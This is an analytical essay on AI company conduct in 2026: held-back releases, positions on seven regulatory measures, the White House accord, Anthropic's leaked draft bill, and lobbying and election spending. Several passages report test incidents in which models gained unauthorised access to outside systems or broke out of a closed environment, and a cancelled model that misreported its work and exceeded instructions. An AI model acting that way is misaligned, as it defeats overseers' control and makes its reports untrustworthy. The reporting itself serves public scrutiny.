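Other large technology firms have also held models back, as Google did with LaMDA. Google also chose not to release the code or a public demonstration of Imagen, an image generator it described in 2022, because people could misuse it and its pictures reproduced social biases. In 2024 Microsoft presented VASA-1, which turns one photograph and a voice recording into a video of a talking face, but said it would not offer the system until it was certain that people would use it responsibly. These decisions show that a large firm can decline to release something it has built. However,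 because they concern deception and bias, they are weak evidence of how either company would treat a model that could help cause mass deaths.

In January 2026, xAI limited Grok's image tools after an outcry over sexual images of real people that users had made with them. This prominent restriction came after release and was more a response to harm and public pressure than a precaution.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model. Moonshot thus gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement on the test, but the model it released was still much better at hacking than the previous one.

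This approach suits a company that publishes its weights, as Moonshot did in November. Restricting access would have protected people only until the weights were public, and anyone who downloads a model can remove the filters around it. They can also train it on the missing material, but that takes some skill and effort. OpenAI faced the same problem in July 2025, when it postponed its first open-weight model in years for more safety tests. Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI published the weights about three weeks later than planned.

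### Why the leaders have more to hold back

Anthropic and OpenAI account for three of the four main cases. They also have the two highest scores in the AI Safety Index, which seems to support the first claim, but they have built some of the most capable models too, and a company can hold back a dangerous ability only if its models have it.

Suppose two equally careful companies would each hold back a model if doing so gave defenders useful time to prepare. The first company builds a model in April that can break into well-protected systems, and it restricts access while software makers repair their products. The second company builds a similar model in August. By then the software makers have repaired many of the flaws and the first company may be selling a public version, so a delay would achieve less, and the second company releases its model immediately. Only the first company now has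 a record of restraint, although both followed the same rule.

A count of held-back models therefore partly measures which companies are at the frontier. For the same reason, it is unfair to take the fact that a company behind the frontier hasn't held a model back as proof that it is careless.

A fairer test is how a company treats each model that crosses its own danger threshold. OpenAI has released at least three models that it rated Critical for hacking. It delayed the first, GPT-6 Astra. The other two, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, have the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra also reached the High level for helping to improve AI. Both went to paying users on launch day, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). These releases show that a Critical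 rating leads to extra safeguards, and to a delay only if those safeguards aren't ready. They don't show that OpenAI had become careless, because it could build on the safeguards it had developed for the first model.

This measure is also biased, because companies set their own thresholds and run most of the tests. A company that doesn't look for dangerous abilities won't find a reason to wait. DeepSeek and Mistral don't have a published safety framework, so outsiders have no threshold to hold them to. Outsiders may also never hear of a model that a company abandons early. The unnamed model that OpenAI deactivated might have remained unknown without the attack on Hugging Face.

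Meta is now close to the frontier. If its Muse Spark 1.3 is as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra, Meta faced the same decision as OpenAI. Its choice would be better evidence of its attitude to severe risks than the delay of a personal assistant.

Even among leading AI companies, the more careful one isn't always the one that holds back more. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some model work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had traditionally been the more publicly cautious of the two.

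But a company with weaker safeguards has more to fix. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all of its models' tool use. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, but only after Anthropic accidentally connected them to the internet, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of a closed environment. Only OpenAI paused, which could mean that Anthropic was better prepared or that it was too confident in its own assessment.

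### Could there be other reasons?

A company might restrict a model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone, and then present the shortage as caution. A shortage would give it a reason to limit how much people use the model, through high prices or quotas, but not what they use it for. Anthropic limited the kinds of use when it released Fable 5 with guardrails and kept Mythos 5 restricted. A shortage could still explain some of the nine weeks before that release. It doesn't explain OpenAI's slowdown in August well, because the new monitoring used more computing power.

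The unfinished-product explanation is harder to dismiss. Businesses don't want a model that misreports its own work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to cancel GPT-6.1. It may also have known that a better model was coming. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If managers could foresee this in September, OpenAI gave up little by skipping a version. The explanation fits Muse even better, because an insecure personal agent is a bad product.

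Competition can also give a company a reason to wait. When OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in 2025, AiNews pointed out that Moonshot and other rivals were releasing powerful open models. OpenAI might have wanted more time to avoid an embarrassing comparison. But it also did substantial safety work, which included training the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and it published the results.

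The most common suspicion is that companies hold models back for publicity, because calling a model too dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. OpenAI gave Axios the news of the Astra slowdown first, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public that summer. Publicity is a poor explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Journal had reported it, and the faults OpenAI described were not flattering. Anthropic would have taken a large risk by exaggerating Mythos's abilities to 150 organisations that could test them.

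OpenAI may also have paused to keep its researchers, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom. He told Axios he thought the company was making a legitimate effort, but that more of its researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. Pressure from staff is a commercial motive, because researchers are expensive to replace. But it affects only companies where many employees would quit over safety, so it may be one way a company's safety orientation changes what it releases.

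## Do less safety-focused companies oppose regulation more?

A company that voluntarily holds back a model can release it whenever it chooses, but not if a law requires the delay. Its position on binding rules therefore shows whether it would accept restraint that it doesn't control. If the common account is right, the companies with the lowest safety scores should oppose such rules most.

### Positions on seven measures

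Seven measures have drawn enough attention for AI companies to take sides:

- SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of very expensive models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down.
- SB 53, the milder law that California adopted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models and tell the state about serious safety incidents.
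- New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same disclosure rules and gives a state regulator some power to add detail.
- Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent firm, which the developer hires and pays.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. It covers transparency, copyright and the management of severe risks.
- Federal preemption would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, with or without a federal law to replace them.
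- The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would require safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. It would also let the US Commerce Department suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

In the table, "conditional" means support with reservations or support for only part of a measure, and "group" means that a trade association took the position for its members. Support for preemption is usually the less strict position.

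| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU code | Preemption | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | conditional | support | unknown | support | support | conditional | unknown |
| OpenAI | opposed | support (later) | support (later) | support | support | support | unknown |
| Google | opposed | opposed (group) | opposed (group) | opposed (group) | support | conditional | neutral (group) |
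| Meta | opposed | unknown | opposed (group) | opposed (group) | opposed | support | unknown |
| Microsoft | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | support | unknown | unknown |
| xAI | support | unknown | unknown | unknown | conditional | unknown | unknown |
| Nvidia | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | support | unknown |

Most of the entries on state laws and preemption come from the Future of Life Institute, whose evidence sheets link to company letters, trade associations' comments and news reports. The EU column shows which companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta publicly refused to sign. Nvidia's single entry is based on a December 2025 remark to reporters by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that state-by-state rules would bring the industry to a halt.

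Nearly half of the entries (22) are unknown, and 17 of those belong to Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia. A company without a public position isn't necessarily neutral, since it can lobby legislators in private.

The FRONTIER Act column is almost empty. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Google, welcomed the debate about the bill but neither endorsed nor opposed it. *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects praise for the bill from researchers and advocacy groups, but none from the seven companies.

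Trade associations make it harder to tell what a company wants. A company can oppose a bill through an association without using its own name, but the association may also take a position that some members don't share. TechNet opposed SB 53 because it considered the bill too broad and feared that disclosures could expose trade secrets. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed SB 315. The two "opposed" entries for SB 315 both come from that association, so they count as one piece of evidence.

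### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's position changed the most, and more than once. In 2023 Altman urged senators to require licences for AI developers, while the company lobbied EU officials to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year. In 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

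On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that the blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the approach of the California, New York and Illinois measures. By September the company wanted "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), also endorsed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on screening synthetic DNA orders. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not supported some of these bills before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

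The change is real but smaller than a comparison of 2024 with 2026 suggests, partly because the bills became easier to support. SB 1047 would have required companies to take steps before release that SB 53 only requires them to describe. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls SB 53 light-touch by design and notes that a company can comply without disclosing anything meaningful. Bullock's example is xAI, which published a bare-bones framework that describes its precautions in general terms.

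OpenAI also tends to endorse bills late. It now calls itself a supporter of SB 53, but the Future of Life Institute found no public position from OpenAI on that bill. In 2025 OpenAI had urged California's governor to align with federal and global frameworks instead of adding separate state requirements. The four California bills it endorsed in September 2026 had already passed the legislature. An endorsement at that stage can still help persuade a governor to sign, but it comes too late to stop other companies from weakening the text.

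In April 2026, OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB 3444, which would limit when people can sue an AI developer over a catastrophe. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the protection would cover harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. To qualify, a company would have to publish safety reports and must not have acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI also supported a separate bill that would require it to disclose more.

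Anthropic moved from qualified support for SB 1047 to asking for stricter rules than legislators had proposed. It had raised concerns about the bill and helped shape the final version, which Amodei judged likely to do more good than harm. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models and wrote that the government should block or reverse a release that fails high safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described these ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

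By November, the five developers most vocal about policy wanted quite different things. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared their main policy statements:

| Company | Who checks a model before release? | Can the government stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a new government agency | yes, if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
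| OpenAI | the existing federal testing centre, CAISI | not addressed |
| Google | the developer, which certifies the model to an industry-funded body under government supervision | no discretionary power to block |
| Microsoft (2023) | a new regulator | yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | nobody, but the government gets access to partly trained models | no |

Meta's Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. This is the clearest opposition to binding safety rules from any of the five companies, and Meta has the lowest safety score of the four that the Future of Life Institute grades. Google's plan includes annual audits, but it is less strict than it sounds because the auditors would start by checking whether a company had followed its own procedures.

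Microsoft's licensing proposal is stricter than any of the seven measures, but it is three years old. More recently, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that people should not automatically see regulation as a bad thing (Gao, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*), though this does not commit Microsoft to supporting any bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes both Microsoft and Meta. One part of that framework, the SANDBOX Act, would let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules while they test AI products.

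Public opinion may explain some of the movement. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). A company that expects a strict law has a reason to support a moderate one while it still can. That reason became stronger in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Incoming committee chairs have already promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

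### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the signatories agreed companies should have:

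1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

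Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. By then, Meta had disclosed a test incident of this kind, as had OpenAI and Anthropic.

The accord creates no legal duties, so until a legislature acts, a company that ignores it risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but not a fine. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord leaves open that its steps may later become law. Trump also talked about a committee of about ten people to oversee it.

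Outside audits could still change what the signatories do, since none of the five AI developers among them had reported an independent check of its internal tests. But Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028, so some signatories gave up little by agreeing to audits.

The accord is nearly useless as evidence about the companies, because Anthropic and xAI, the highest and lowest scorers among the American developers, signed the same text. Their reasons may have differed, since a company can sign the accord either as a first step towards binding rules or as a substitute for them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

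### Anthropic's draft bill

A bill that a company writes is better evidence of its position on regulation than an essay or a pledge, because its lawyers have to choose who gets which powers. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had written and been circulating confidentially in Congress. Safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

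The draft was also weaker than what Anthropic had publicly requested. The middle column below follows the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues, and the right-hand column follows Stanciuc.

| Question | Anthropic's public proposals | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model? | a new agency | the government, after convincing a court |
| How great must the danger be? | a significant risk of catastrophic harm | an imminent catastrophic risk |
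| Who evaluates the companies? | independent assessors, possibly assigned at random | evaluators who need no licence |
| What happens to state laws? | they stay unless the federal law is at least as strong | some of them lose their force |

The word "imminent" makes the standard harder to meet. Suppose tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but nobody knows of anyone planning to use it that way. An agency could reasonably call this a significant risk, but it would have more trouble persuading a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

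Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use the word "imminent", so the larger difference between them is who decides. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for an initial 45 days on a written finding. The company then gets a quick hearing at which the government has to prove its case. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove its case before suspending the model, which could stay in use in the meantime.

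Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. This answers the objection about preemption but not those about unlicensed evaluators and the need to go to court. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed that the lab long associated with safety was now on the defensive.

Anthropic has a good reason to want a court involved. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock argues that even if the danger justified the order, the department relied on powers not designed for AI models and gave the company no due process. After this, Anthropic might reasonably fear that an official could block its main product for political reasons. The FRONTIER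 Act addresses the same fear with a hearing after the order, which is quicker in an emergency.

The draft may also have been an opening offer. Republicans still controlled Congress in October, and a lobbyist who wanted their votes had to leave out provisions they would reject. But this doesn't explain every weakness, because Anthropic asked for less than some Republicans had already sponsored in the FRONTIER Act, which included licensed verifiers and a suspension power.

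### Safety orientation, size or business model?

The companies' positions partly match their safety scores, even when the scores exclude the index's grades for lobbying. Anthropic, the highest scorer, has supported more demanding rules than any other frontier developer, while Meta, which scores much lower, has resisted such rules in both the United States and Europe.

Safety scores match positions on regulation less closely for the companies between those two. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have almost the same safety score, yet OpenAI endorsed SB 315 while Google's trade association fought it. Only four companies have a recorded position on that bill, and the two with the higher scores supported it. If scores and positions were unrelated, this would happen by chance one time in six.

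SB 1047 is the hardest case to explain by safety orientation, because it was the most demanding of the state bills. Musk supported it and OpenAI and Google opposed it, even though xAI has the lowest score of the American developers. Musk has warned about AI since 2014, so his support may have been sincere. But xAI was then a small company well behind OpenAI, which Musk was suing, and a strict law would have burdened the leading companies most.

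Changes in a company's stance on regulation do not follow its safety orientation either. OpenAI became much friendlier to regulation between 2024 and 2026, yet its grade in the index fell from C+ to C between the last two editions. More capable models and more frequent incidents are a more likely cause of OpenAI's shift than a change in how much its managers care about safety.

Size and company type better explain the difference between OpenAI and Google. Among companies with known positions on the recent state bills, the two specialist labs supported them and the two large technology firms opposed them. A plausible reason is that Google and Meta have many other products to protect. They pay trade associations to resist regulation of all kinds, and a strict AI law could become a model for rules on their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to lose from that precedent. Compliance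 costs can't be the reason, since Google can afford an audit more easily than Anthropic can. But this explanation rests on only two large firms, and Microsoft's position on these bills could confirm or undermine it.

How directly a rule affects a company is a weaker explanation for whether the company opposes it. The same thresholds apply to all four companies, and a power to block dangerous models would affect Anthropic and OpenAI before most others, because their models are among the most capable. Anthropic still asked for that power to be created, though its draft would have made the power hard to use.

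Business model matters most for companies that publish model weights, because rules like SB 1047's shutdown requirement particularly threaten models that nobody can recall. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open weights, lobbied for an exemption for open-source systems in the EU's AI Act. But companies that publish weights don't always oppose regulation. Mistral signed the EU code, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called the AI Act "workable", though far from ideal. Google opposed SB 1047 even though it sells access to its best models through its own servers.

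Nvidia should have a simple interest in avoiding anything that slows AI development, since a slowdown could reduce demand for its chips. Huang's complaint about state laws is consistent with this, as is Nvidia's signing of the accord, whose controls apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models and require little of a chip supplier. But Nvidia has no recorded position on any of the four state measures, so its conduct can't be used to test this explanation.

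Positions on preemption, where federal law overrides state law, follow a different pattern and depend on what each company expects Congress to enact. OpenAI and Meta both favoured preemption in 2025, despite their different safety scores, because one national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state ones. Anthropic opposed that year's federal efforts, which would have put little in place of the state laws, and now accepts preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposals.

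OpenAI's reaction to a federal draft in July 2026 shows that support for a national standard can include welcoming a draft that would block state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's early version of their bill would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. Bullock thought this preemption was too broad for Congress to pass the draft as written. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, called the draft "a productive step forward" and warned of a patchwork of state laws. The sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing the FRONTIER Act. By December, according to Transformer, a revised version would no longer override stronger state laws.

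### Do the rules suit the companies that ask for them?

Critics attribute AI companies' support for regulation to self-interest. They see it as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators end up serving the industry they are supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps out newcomers. By the same argument, strict AI rules would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition because they can afford audits, lawyers and safety teams, while a start-up can't. Mensch claims that some large companies exaggerate existential risk to win rules that lock out smaller ones.

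Regulation can burden small companies more than large ones, because many compliance costs don't shrink with the company. If an annual audit costs $5 million, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% for a company with $50 million.

The leading companies also appear to have unusual access to the people who write the rules. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a White House meeting that led to a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the rulebook private and that smaller labs were unhappy about it. Labs that haven't seen the requirements can't object to them or prepare to meet them.

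The proposals that companies have backed provide further evidence, since each would give the public some protection but also give an established company something it wants. Google's plan would have the industry pay for the body that oversees it. SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would make publishing safety reports a defence against lawsuits. Anthropic's draft would have removed some state laws and made it hard to block a model.

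Legislators have tried to answer the complaint about small companies by exempting them. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes co-sponsor Rep. Scott Franklin as saying that the bill covers only a handful of companies and not start-ups. As introduced, the bill requires annual audits only from developers that have at least $50 million in revenue and have spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. If each audit cost $5 million, three would cost $15 million, or at most 1.5% of that spending. The heaviest duties would apply to about five companies.

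Exemptions don't remove the whole problem. Under the same bill, any company that trains a large enough model would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, even if it had no revenue. A successful challenger would also face the heavier duties just as it began to threaten the leaders. Still, an audit costs much less than the chips such a challenger needs, so chips are a much greater barrier to entry than anything in the bill.

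A more serious problem for the capture argument is that Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and their trade associations fought the RAISE Act and SB 315. Both companies have more money than any AI start-up, so they should have welcomed strict rules if such rules mainly protected firms that can afford them. A defender of the argument could reply that it is the specialist labs that want protection, above all from cheap open models. But OpenAI has signed a letter in favour of open weights, and Lehane wrote that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

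A law may be good even if it helps established companies. Aircraft certification burdens new manufacturers but makes passengers safer. Similarly, a lab can benefit from a speed limit on all labs, as in Gan's model, without having made up the danger that the limit is meant to address.

The provisions a company fights for once a bill exists are more informative about its motives. A company that wants protection from competitors should prefer heavy paperwork, friendly auditors and a regulator with little power to stop a release, while one that wants to prevent a catastrophe should accept auditors it can't choose and a regulator that can act against its models. Anthropic's public proposals come close to what a company worried about catastrophe would accept, but its October draft was closer to what a company worried about competitors would want. The rewrite it promised will therefore be better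 evidence of its motives than anything Amodei has published.

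## How much do AI companies spend on politics, and for what?

US law requires companies to report how much they spend on federal lobbying, but the totals reveal little about what a company wants. Election spending is more informative because the political committees that spend the money must report which candidates they supported or opposed.

### What lobbying filings show and hide

Organisations that lobby the federal government report every quarter how much they spent, who lobbied for them, and on which subjects and bills. They don't have to report whether they supported or opposed a bill, or how they divided the money among subjects. If two companies each spend $200,000 lobbying on the FRONTIER Act, one supporting it and the other opposing it, their filings can look identical.

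The descriptions in federal filings can also be vague. Anthropic filed some of its lobbying under "Computer Industry" and described it as matters related to AI reliability, infrastructure and national security. Federal filings leave out lobbying of state governments, which have made most of the binding American rules on frontier AI, and trade associations report their own spending separately.

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). It also spent the most in the first two quarters. The figures below come mainly from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

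| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | – |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | about $2.3 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Microsoft's first-quarter figure is the roughly $5 million that Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives for the half-year, minus the second-quarter figure. According to the article, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, while OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled it. Anthropic had reported $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024.

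OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the government watchdog POGO. Their spending was up 61% from a year earlier and 23% from the second quarter.

The $7.5 million is probably too high. POGO's percentages imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports add up to less than $5.2 million, because Nvidia spent less than Anthropic that quarter, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Double counting is a likely explanation, because a company's total should already include what it pays outside lobbying firms, as LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains, and those firms report the same fees again. In *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të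 lobimit në Uashington* (2026), the Albanian news site 24 Orë puts the three companies' third-quarter spending at nearly $6 million, which is still a large increase.

### Lobbying as a share of revenue

Large companies can afford more lobbyists, so it seems fairer to compare lobbying spending as a share of revenue, as the table does for 2025. The lobbying totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, except Anthropic's, which comes from Quartz (2026). Revenues are rounded from the companies' published results, and Nvidia's is for the financial year that ended in January 2026. The $10 billion revenue figure for Anthropic is a cautious upper limit.

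| Company | Lobbying | Revenue | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue | Rank by total | Rank by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | $201 billion | $131 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | $17.89 million | $717 billion | $25 | 2 | 5 |
| Alphabet | $13.10 million | $403 billion | $33 | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | $9.36 million | $305 billion | $31 | 4 | 4 |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $216 billion | $23 | 5 | 6 |
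| Anthropic | $3.1 million | under $10 billion | over $310 | 6 | 1 |

Anthropic ranks last in total lobbying spending but first relative to company size, while Amazon drops from second to fifth. Meta is the only company here that ranks near the top on both measures.

The share isn't a good measure of opposition to regulation either. By that measure, Anthropic would be the strongest opponent, even though it has asked for stricter rules than any other frontier developer. Even a small company needs a minimum number of lobbyists if Congress is writing laws about its only product, so the share is high while revenue is low.

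### Why a large total doesn't mean opposition to AI rules

Large technology firms lobby on many subjects that have little to do with AI. In the second quarter, Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety online, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency, according to Axios. Outsiders can't tell whether the share of Meta's lobbying spending that concerns AI rules is closer to a tenth or a half. A tenth of its third-quarter spending would be $590,000, about half of OpenAI's total for the previous quarter, while half would be more than twice OpenAI's total.

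The specialist labs' lobbying totals also combine spending on several issues. OpenAI reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Anthropic's record spending in the first quarter came during a dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces may use its models, so some of the increase may have been unrelated to safety laws.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once in 2025. Software and services companies employed only 30% of them, and the rest worked for industries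 such as health care, finance and defence. The count treats a lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same as one who worked on nothing else, so it is a better measure of how widely interest in AI has spread than of how intensely anyone is lobbying.

Neither count shows which side the lobbyists were on, so reporters have to rely on people who attended the meetings. Henshall (2024) wrote in *TIME* that many companies sounded cooperative about regulation in public but tended to argue for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings. Anthropic's confidential draft bill fits this pattern because it was weaker than the company's public proposals. A company's lobbying budget therefore should not be counted as support for regulation just because its chief executive has called for regulation.

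### The committees in the 2026 midterms

AI money entered the November 2026 US congressional midterm elections mainly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on advertising for or against candidates, but they can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs have to name their donors. Many have a sister nonprofit that doesn't have to, though campaigning can't be the nonprofit's main activity. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

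Most of that money came from two rival networks. Meta set up a third group of committees for elections to state offices.

| Network | Aim | Main known donors | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | a light federal law that overrides state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | $37.6 million |
| Public First | stronger safeguards | Anthropic employees, $3.2 million; a nonprofit with mostly secret donors | $23.3 million |
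| Meta's committees | state lawmakers friendly to the AI industry | Meta, at least $65 million | $1.9 million in an early count |

The amounts for Leading the Future and Public First come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, which are part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The Public First total dates from before the election. Meta's figures come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which found that the two committees holding its $65 million had not yet spent anything.

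Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is far more than its super PACs have reported raising. Some of the difference may have gone to its nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not disclose its donors.

### Company money and personal money

Of the leading developers, only Meta is known to have put tens of millions of dollars of its own money into election committees. Its vice-president of public policy, Brian Rice, justified the spending by citing a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" in the states, Quartz reported. The spending is stronger evidence of Meta's political aims than its lobbying total, because the company said what the money was for. Meta also has a low safety score, so the spending fits the claim that less safety-oriented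 companies fight regulation harder.

OpenAI's connection to Leading the Future is through personal donations from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. White's tracker groups gifts by the donor's employer, so the $25 million can look like OpenAI's. Andreessen and Horowitz run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI but also has stakes in many other AI companies and its own reasons to want light regulation.

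The Brockmans' gift still complicates OpenAI's support for state laws. In 2026 the company endorsed the approach of New York's RAISE Act, while a network that its president had helped to fund was spending $8.2 million to keep Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act, out of Congress. OpenAI did not choose how the network spent the money, but it can't expect legislators to judge its position by its official statements alone when its president helped to fund the network.

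Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs, but barred it from using the gift to influence federal elections. Many news outlets had assumed the money would pay for election advertising before Transformer revealed the restriction in *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked about a law that stops government contractors from making political contributions.

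The restricted gift could still help the network's campaigning indirectly. If Anthropic pays for public education, the nonprofit can keep other donors' money for elections. The tax rules are also usually read as requiring campaigning to stay below half of the nonprofit's spending, so each extra dollar spent on education allows up to about one more dollar of campaigning, if other donors fund it. Some educational advertising comes close to campaigning. One ad told voters that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him about AI safeguards.

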